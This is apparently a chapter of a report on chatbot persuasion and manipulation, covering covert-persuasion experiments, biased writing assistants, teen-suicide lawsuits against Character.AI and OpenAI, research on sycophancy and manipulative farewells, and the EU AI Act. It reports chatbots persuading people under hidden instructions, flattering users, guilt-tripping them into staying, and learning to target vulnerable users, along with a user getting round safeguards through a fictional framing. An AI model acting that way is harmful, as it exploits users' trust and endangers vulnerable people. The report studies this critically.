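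So the researchers put an economic news story at the top of each user's daily digest and added suggested questions about economics and finance to the platform's home page. Every group got both features, so the comparison between groups remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Even with the changes, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

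### A tenth of the effect of one open conversation

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for the side argued, on a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

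The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero on the full set of questions, and is not distinguishable from zero on the single question about $1,500 a month. The comparison also somewhat favors the open conversation, because participants in that group answered the questions right after the chat, while those in the covert group might have seen the chatbot's last argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted.

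Since 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, the average understates the effect on those who did. If the chatbot affected only those people, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues did the same calculation counting only people with whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, and got 0.068. Both figures are less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the scarcity of openings explains only part of the difference.

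Much of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot wrote. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Repeating the argument didn't seem to help. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

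The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations had provided an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had provided one in the week before it. What people chose to talk about determined which group they were in, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

A chatbot with a hidden aim can evidently persuade people who are already discussing the right subject, so secrecy itself was not the obstacle. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Confidential instructions told it to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and to give the other half a balanced account. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. About 0.10 standard deviations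 of that difference remained three weeks later, and nine weeks after the instruction ended the effect was too small to detect.

### Why the laboratory figures are higher

Researchers paid people to sit through a political argument in the laboratory experiments where models beat champion debaters. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is the harder part. Text is nearly free to generate, but he cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75 once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

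In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because polls miss for many reasons and the advertisements may have prevented a worse result. Tadepalli also gives an example more relevant to chatbots, in which a campaign had a chatbot text voters and only 1.7% replied.

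The field experiment avoids the main weakness of laboratory studies, but it tested only one issue. The researchers expect smaller effects on subjects where people have already taken sides, as the doorstep experiments in general elections would suggest. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so they probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary users would. They also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

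A determined company could go further than the researchers did. It could train the model to persuade, which they did not try, or feed it biased sources. It would also have users who had relied on its chatbot for years rather than a month.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week of late September, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. On Election Day, the share about elections or voting was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes voters asking ChatGPT for the same kind of help.

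The experiment ended in September, before most of this happened. People who asked the chatbot about a judge they had never heard of were raising the subject themselves, and they had no party label to guide them. Neither a shortage of openings to discuss politics nor firm opinions would protect them much from a biased answer.

### Suggestions for the next sentence

A writing assistant, unlike a chatbot, doesn't have to wait for its user to raise a subject, because the user has already chosen one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, now a very old model, and a hidden instruction made it favour one side.

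People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The writers' own opinions also moved. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

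Laziness explains some of the change in the posts, since the assistant had more influence on people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who spent four to six minutes still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side. Even among participants whose views the suggestions opposed, only 30% noticed that the suggestions were one-sided.

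The study did not measure opinions before the task, so the change had to be inferred from differences between groups. A newer study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several researchers from the first study, addressed this in its second experiment by asking people for their views weeks in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The two experiments had 2,582 participants and covered subjects such as standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. In the first experiment, biased suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the open conversation about basic income did.

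Reading the same arguments as a list changed opinions less than receiving them while writing. The shift also appeared when the analysis included the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not help, nor did telling them afterwards, whereas the short warning halved persuasion in political conversations. People may find it harder to discount a sentence they are in the middle of writing than a statement from a chatbot they distrust.

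Researchers have not settled how this happens. People may change their opinions to match what they have just written, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments easier to think of. *Reactive Writers* (2026) supports something like the second explanation. It found that people writing with an opinionated assistant spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ones it suggested. None of these experiments shows how long the change in opinion lasts.

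A writing assistant also makes it harder to say who is speaking. Suppose a resident emails her councillor about a planned cycle lane, and her email program's suggestions are slanted against it. She received the suggestions, but the councillor sees her as the email's author and counts it as one more objection from the public. She read every word and pressed send, so she should answer for any false claim in it. She cannot easily answer for the slant, because she probably did not notice it.

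The slant may also be unintended, because models can lean to one side without being told to. *IssueBench* (2025) tests for this with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues. As with accuracy, the developer is best placed to run such a test and publish the result. The maker of the email program shares responsibility for a marked slant if it then sees the slant and leaves it in place.

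### A small effect as a defence

Suppose a company gave its chatbot the covert instruction from the field experiment, and a journalist found out. The company might reply that it bears no responsibility because the average shift, 0.034 standard deviations, is close to zero.

The argument has some merit on outcome harm. A user who claimed the chatbot had changed her vote would have almost no chance of proving it. A regulator with a small staff could reasonably start with shopping assistants, where hidden instructions have had much larger effects. The size of the effect should also limit any penalty.

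But the company deserves no credit for the small effect. It wanted to change people's minds, and it controlled most of the conditions that kept the effect small. The researchers nearly doubled their chatbot's reach within three weeks by adding a news story and some suggested questions, and a company could do the same at any time. It also could not have known in advance that it would fail, since the researchers themselves had expected to reach almost everybody.

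The defence also leaves out process harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a household budget assumes it is designed to help with that. If the company has also instructed it to change her view of a policy, the company has used her trust for a purpose it concealed, whether or not her view changes. Unlike the participants in the experiment, ordinary users have not agreed to this. The wrong is minor when it consists of two sentences about basic income. Ordering the company to remove the instruction and tell users about it would be proportionate, much like the order against the German clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications.

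### Multiplying by ten million

The opposite argument is that tiny effects become serious when a chatbot has a vast audience. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes this argument about writing assistants, warning that a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

If the 1-point change in support for a monthly payment held for 10 million users, it would amount to 100,000 people. A larger audience makes the effect matter more, but it doesn't make the estimate more certain. The confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the result could be anything from 160,000 people moving the other way to 370,000 moving as intended.

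The calculation also depends on which 10 million users are counted. The experimental chatbot argued against each person's own view, but a company promoting basic income would gain nothing from users who already supported it. The 10 million would have to be people who did not already support it and who used the chatbot about as much as the paid participants did. Their change of view would also have to last until they voted. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a guess at what might happen under favourable conditions, and it is not enough reason to blame a company for that many votes.

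Still, the argument is sound as a reason for precaution. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. A company doesn't need to know whether it would sway 100,000 people or none to see that it is taking a risk with a public decision, and it can avoid that risk simply by leaving the instruction out. An accidental slant is different, because finding and correcting one takes work. How much work is reasonable depends partly on the size of the audience, and a model with hundreds of millions of users justifies far more testing than one with a few thousand.

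Scale cannot be the whole complaint, because most people accept partisan newspapers, which may also shift the views of a large readership slightly. A newspaper's readers know which side it is on and can buy another paper. The chatbot's users would have no such choice as long as the company kept its instruction secret.

### Whether open persuasion is easier to regulate

Velez and colleagues draw a fairly reassuring conclusion. They argue that a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to change many minds, and that such persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

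The evidence on customers is mixed. People in the covert group felt slightly more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13), and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Being paid to take part may have kept some of them chatting, so the experiment can't show how many would have left a free product. Persuasion was much easier to recognise in the open conversation, where the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade rose by 1.55 standard deviations.

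Detection by outsiders looks more promising. A covert instruction has to affect what the chatbot writes, so an auditor can send it the same questions every month and look for changes. In the experiment, the biased chatbot mentioned basic income in 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. An auditor who sent a hundred suitable messages could expect about eleven mentions, enough to stand out if the chatbot had rarely brought up the subject before. But the auditor would need to guess the right subject, and to use accounts with realistic histories if the company treated users differently according to their views.

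Asking the chatbot about its instructions is less reliable. Grok revealed its instruction to users, but in the researchers' tests DeepSeek V3.2, the model most participants used, did not reveal its instructions when asked. The developer has some responsibility because it can train a model to refuse covert political instructions, or at least not to deny having them.

Regulators who find open persuasion must also decide what to do about it. Arguing for a policy is lawful in any democracy, and a government that decided which political arguments a chatbot could make would be more dangerous than most chatbots. A rule requiring the company to disclose its instructions would avoid that problem. xAI has gone some way towards this by publishing Grok's system prompts. An instruction like the one in the experiment would be easy to spot in them if the published prompt is the one in use, but a slant that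 came from training would not appear there.

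## Character.AI and ChatGPT in court over vulnerable users

The basic income experiment measured a small average effect across thousands of adults. The American lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI concern far fewer people, many of them teenagers, whose families allege that long conversations with a chatbot contributed to their deaths. Nearly all of the families' claims about the chatbots are still unproven, and a judge who lets a case go ahead at an early stage has not decided that they are true.

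### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters, many of which its users created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked for months to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and became attached to it. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, its two founders, and Google. She alleged that Character Technologies had programmed its chatbots to pass as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

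In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Futurism reported, but allowed claims that the app was defective and the companies had been negligent. Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and given Character Technologies access to essential infrastructure. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that Google could therefore be liable as the maker of a component. The same theory could apply to a developer whose model another company deploys.

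Character Technologies and Google settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

By then Character.AI had introduced a separate model for minors and later barred them from open-ended chats. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs and possible liability from lawsuits among its reasons. Disney had already agreed to buy some of its assets for $20 million. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the case asking for protections for any consumer data sold.

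The bankruptcy shows a weakness of relying on lawsuits, because families who win damages from an insolvent company may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors. It therefore matters more whether a richer supplier such as Google is also liable, and the case for requiring safeguards before release is stronger.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025.

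| What the Raines allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts | He had such thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT |
| It discouraged him from confiding in his mother | It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
| It gave him information about suicide methods | He got around its safeguards by saying he was creating a character, and also found information elsewhere |

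The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. They say OpenAI had earlier removed a safeguard that would have ended such conversations. OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility, arguing among other things that Adam had broken its terms of use.

Both accounts of what ChatGPT said about getting help could be true. A hundred referrals are good evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time. They count for less if ChatGPT also talked a frightened boy out of telling his mother, because that conversation may have mattered more than all the referrals.

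*OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports that a California judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. By 1 December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause that case in favor of a parallel one in state court. Both rulings concerned where and when courts would hear the cases, and neither decided whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused a death.

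On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. These states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent.

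OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before that launch. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

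The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes their model, a New Mexico case in which Meta has to pay $942 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. A state can base such a claim on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, so it doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT's words caused a particular death, which is among the hardest questions in the families' cases. But a company could largely avoid such a claim by describing its product's risks honestly, without changing the product. The states' second claim, that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, would help in that situation. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both claims.

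### How approval teaches a model to agree

The alleged mechanism begins with sycophancy, which a model can learn when its developer trains it on human ratings. If a user says that nobody understands him, a sympathetic "you're right" may get a higher rating than asking whether that is true.

OpenAI described an instance of this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025. An update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it. The episode shows that OpenAI could make its model more or less flattering, although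 the update cannot have affected Adam Raine, who died two weeks before its release.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint from October 2025. They first found that 11 models responding to requests for personal advice endorsed the user's actions 50% more often than people did. Then they ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. The flattering version left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

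A company therefore cannot rely on customers to complain, because the people whose judgement suffered were more satisfied. The study is good evidence that flattery hardens a person's view, but it measured intentions after a short exchange about an ordinary quarrel, so it provides no evidence about suicide.

Long conversations may make this worse, because each reply responds to everything the user and the model have already written. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user comes back with a stronger version. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) models this process with a simulated user who updates his beliefs correctly on the evidence he sees. Even this user could become confident of something false when the chatbot favoured evidence for his current view. Neither preventing the chatbot from inventing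 facts nor telling the user that it might be sycophantic removed the problem. This is a mathematical result about an imaginary user, but it weakens the idea that only foolish or ill people are at risk.

OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training could degrade. A chatbot might suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but later give an answer its training should have prevented. The people who depend on the chatbot most are also the most likely to have such long conversations.

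### Chatbots that do not want to say goodbye

Companion apps also have a commercial reason to keep conversations going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper by Julian De Freitas (not the Character.AI founder with the same surname) and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbots answered 37% of farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something the user would miss, or writing as if they were physically holding the user back. One app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

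The researchers then reproduced the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. People who got a manipulative reply to their goodbye then engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much as those who got a neutral one. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it.

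The multiple makes the effect sound larger than it is, because most people write very little after saying goodbye. The participants had no long relationship with the chatbot, so the experiments cannot show how the tactics affect a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. The study also doesn't establish whether the companies designed the tactics or the models learned them from fiction and users' ratings. That matters for moral blame, but any company can find the tactics by testing its own app with a few hundred goodbyes.

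### Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting protected speech, including through damages in a lawsuit. Character Technologies argued that the amendment therefore barred Garcia's entire case. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out the argument, which relies on many court decisions dismissing claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

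Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she declined to decide the question at that stage because the defendants had not shown why the output should count as speech. Courthouse News therefore overstated the decision when it reported a ruling that language models are not speech.

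Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, argues that chatbot output is not protected because no human intends to express anything by it. The best reply comes from the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer. In the Libertarian Guide essay *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Bambauer says that Florida clearly could not ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor. This seems right, because such a ban would harm readers whether or not the model intended anything. The free-speech group FIRE made a similar case against the ruling.

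Protecting readers from political censorship does not, however, require giving companies immunity for everything a chatbot writes. Scanlon's early principle relied on listeners being able to weigh reasons for themselves, which is hard to assume of a 14-year-old in crisis. Courts also distinguish between a message and the system that delivers it. In August 2026 a federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what will interest a child are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

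The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, will test the limits of this distinction. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his sessions. Philosophers have written about suffering for thousands of years, and a court should not make a company pay because its chatbot discussed the subject. A claim that the company should have noticed a child in danger and interrupted the conversation would be much easier to reconcile with free speech.

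### Section 230 and who wrote the words

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. This is why people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. In September 2026, Google used it to defeat, at least for now, a suit over fraudulent apps in its store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

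Section 230 looks like a weak defence for text a model has written, though a stronger one where a chatbot merely displays someone else's page. The statute does not protect anyone who is responsible even in part for creating the information, and the model composed the replies. The Munich court treated Google's summaries as Google's own statements for roughly the same reason. A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written, both in its training text and in the user's messages. Character.AI would have a slightly better argument than OpenAI, since users often wrote the descriptions of its characters. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so Conway did not rule on it.

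### Whether a chatbot can be a defective product

A manufacturer can be liable for a product that is dangerous because of its design or the lack of a proper warning. Under *strict liability*, the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The Raines make such a claim, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

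Companies reply that a conversation is a service or a set of ideas, and that product liability law covers physical things. Their best precedent is a 1991 case about two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, reasoning that authors and publishers would otherwise have to fear a lawsuit over every idea a reader might act on.

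Conway tried to separate the app's design from its content. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This distinction works well for defects such as missing age checks. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) compares the ruling with cases against social networks, where claimants challenged endless feeds and notifications instead of the posts.

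Sycophancy is harder to classify, because it results from training but is also a quality of every sentence the model writes. The better view is that it can be a design defect, if the claimant identifies a general tendency rather than an opinion. A model that agrees with whatever its user believes has no viewpoint of its own for the First Amendment to protect. Unlike the encyclopaedia, which gave every reader the same text, a chatbot also adjusts its replies to the person and can respond to signs of danger.

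A claimant must usually also show that a safer design was possible. Flourish's farewells and OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update both help to show this. Character.AI's later restrictions on minors may help less, because American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof that the earlier version was defective. The German court in the Aesthetify case, by contrast, used the clinic's quick fix against it.

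### What care a company owes its users

Negligence requires a *duty of care*, an obligation to take reasonable steps against a foreseeable risk. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged one, because the defendants had released the app to the public and "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they could control.

The companies worry that such a duty has no obvious limit. Almost any risk is foreseeable for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a company that must prevent every tragedy may make its chatbot refuse to discuss grief or depression at all. OpenAI made a narrower argument in September 2026, when the widow of a man killed in the 2025 Florida State University shooting sued it, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT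 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That argument depends on what OpenAI's systems could detect. It is a good defence if the gunman's questions looked like idle curiosity, but a poor one in the Raines' case if monitoring software repeatedly flagged the boy's messages. The Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case said that knowing a model sometimes errs does not make a company negligent. But knowing that a particular user is in danger calls for much more than a general warning.

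### Whether the user's own act breaks the chain

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends other people's legal responsibility for their earlier conduct. In line with this tradition, OpenAI's lawyers stressed Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the other places he looked for information when they answered the Raines' lawsuit. Suicide usually has several causes, and it would be unfair to make a company pay for a death that would have happened anyway.

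The families' best reply is that an act cannot break the chain of causation if the safeguard existed to prevent that act. A company that monitors for signs of suicide foresees it. In the litigation over social media and schools, the *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California similarly rejected claims that depended on other people's conduct only where that conduct was "non-foreseeable". A user's earlier illness therefore helps both sides, because it suggests another cause but also makes the danger more foreseeable to a company that could see the signs.

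Proving what difference the chatbot made will still be difficult. But unlike most people who complain of persuasion, the families have a complete record of what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied. If a teenager said he wanted to tell his parents, and then did not after the chatbot advised against it, a jury could reasonably infer that the advice affected him, even though no experiment can show what he would have done otherwise.

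### When most users are unharmed

A company might respond with evidence that its average user is unharmed or even better off, and some of this evidence is good. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, and most people who ask ChatGPT for advice come to no harm.

But averages can hide rare harms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans. An experiment the size of the basic income one, with 3,160 ordinary users, would include only about five such people. If a chatbot seriously harmed those five and slightly helped everyone else, its average effect would probably still be positive.

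Training a model on users' approval can lead it to treat vulnerable people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when no more than 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who tests only typical users could therefore miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show that any commercial chatbot manipulates vulnerable users in this way.

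A company's duties should grow with what it knows about its users. Every large developer now knows that some of its users are in crisis, so it should test long conversations with simulated users who are suicidal or delusional. Once a system has flagged a particular person, the company can no longer defend itself by citing the average effect on users, just as a barman can't excuse serving a visibly drunk customer because the others are sober. The company should then at least stop the model from agreeing with dangerous beliefs and direct the person to human help. Using what it knows to keep the person talking would be far worse than failing to notice, and would be a serious process harm even if no further harm followed. European Union law separately prohibits exploiting vulnerability.

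Requiring this has drawbacks. A company can recognise people in crisis only by scanning private conversations, and a clumsy system would interrupt many people who are writing fiction or mourning a friend. Some of them might stop confiding in anything. These are reasons to limit the duty to strong or repeated signs and to prefer a gentle response over a locked account, but they do not justify ignoring signs that the company already collects.

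### The first laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have written part of this duty into law. New York's statute, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies that run AI companions to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

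California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It too requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and they must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This could simplify some claims, because a missing crisis procedure is easier to prove than a defect in a model's personality.

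The reminders are probably the least useful part. People can become attached to something they know is artificial, so Setzer's family does not need to argue that he believed Daenerys was a real woman. Like the labels in the bookshop, a notice every three hours does not change what the chatbot writes or make it less flattering. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted features that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that provision. Neither law specifically prohibits a chatbot from making a lonely user feel guilty for saying goodbye.

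## The European ban on manipulative AI, and how manipulation is tested

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright, unlike the New York and California laws on companion chatbots. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that cause such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

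The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets both bans. Its interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The conditions of the ban

An authority applying Article 5(1)(a) must first identify a technique. *Subliminal* techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice. *Purposefully manipulative* techniques exploit a bias, an emotional weakness or a difficult situation, and they count even if the person notices them but cannot resist. *Deceptive* techniques present false or misleading information. A model's ordinary factual errors may not count as deception if the developer has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

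The ban applies only if the technique has either the objective or the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, so a company can break the law without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour.

The distortion must also be substantial, meaning that the technique "appreciably" impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. The European Commission takes its test from EU consumer law, under which an authority considers how an average member of the targeted group would probably react. Nobody has to prove that a particular customer changed her mind, which persuasion research can rarely do. If a system tailors its messages to individuals, the authority can consider the effect on one person instead.

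Finally, the person's changed behaviour must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise hard without resting or drinking water. The company wanted to make people healthier, but the ban still applies if a user could foreseeably have a heart attack and the company did not take appropriate precautions. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not serious enough. In less obvious cases, authorities consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

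### One sales chatbot, two prices

Otto, an invented chatbot, sells extended warranties for an online appliance shop. Its system prompt tells it to say whatever is needed to sell a warranty with every washing machine. Otto tells a customer named Lena that two in five of these machines fail in their third year, that a leak could ruin the flat below, and that the €120 price ends at midnight. Otto has made up the failure rate and the deadline. Lena had not wanted a warranty, but she buys one.

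| Condition | Does Otto meet it? |
|---|---|
| Technique | Yes. The failure rate and the deadline are deceptive |
| Objective or effect | Yes. The shop told Otto to sell by any means, and the effect would be enough without that |
| Distorted behaviour | Probably. An average customer might well buy a warranty she would otherwise have refused |
| Impaired decision | Probably. Nobody can judge a warranty on a false failure rate |
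| Significant harm | Probably not. Few customers would suffer serious financial damage from losing €120 |

The last condition is probably not met, which would put Otto outside the ban. If Otto used the same invented figures and deadline to sell a €12,000 roof repair on credit to a man who could not afford the repayments, the ban would probably apply, because the customer would have much more to lose.

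Many small losses are unlikely to add up to a significant harm, so a large number of customers might not change the result. If 100,000 people bought the warranty, they would lose €12 million in total. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. It adds that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

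The shop would still be breaking the law, because EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive selling even when it causes no significant harm. The German court in the Aesthetify case applied such rules to a chatbot. The AI Act's ban mainly adds much higher fines, a direct duty on developers, and protection for people who are not buying anything.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

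Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority must show that a system exploited people's vulnerability, distorted their behaviour and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. It does not have to show a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, because the people the article protects may already be less able to make an informed choice. The European Commission gives the examples of an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that directs advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Being deeply in debt can count as a vulnerable economic situation, so a lender that paid for a chatbot to promote payday loans to desperate customers would be taking a serious legal risk.

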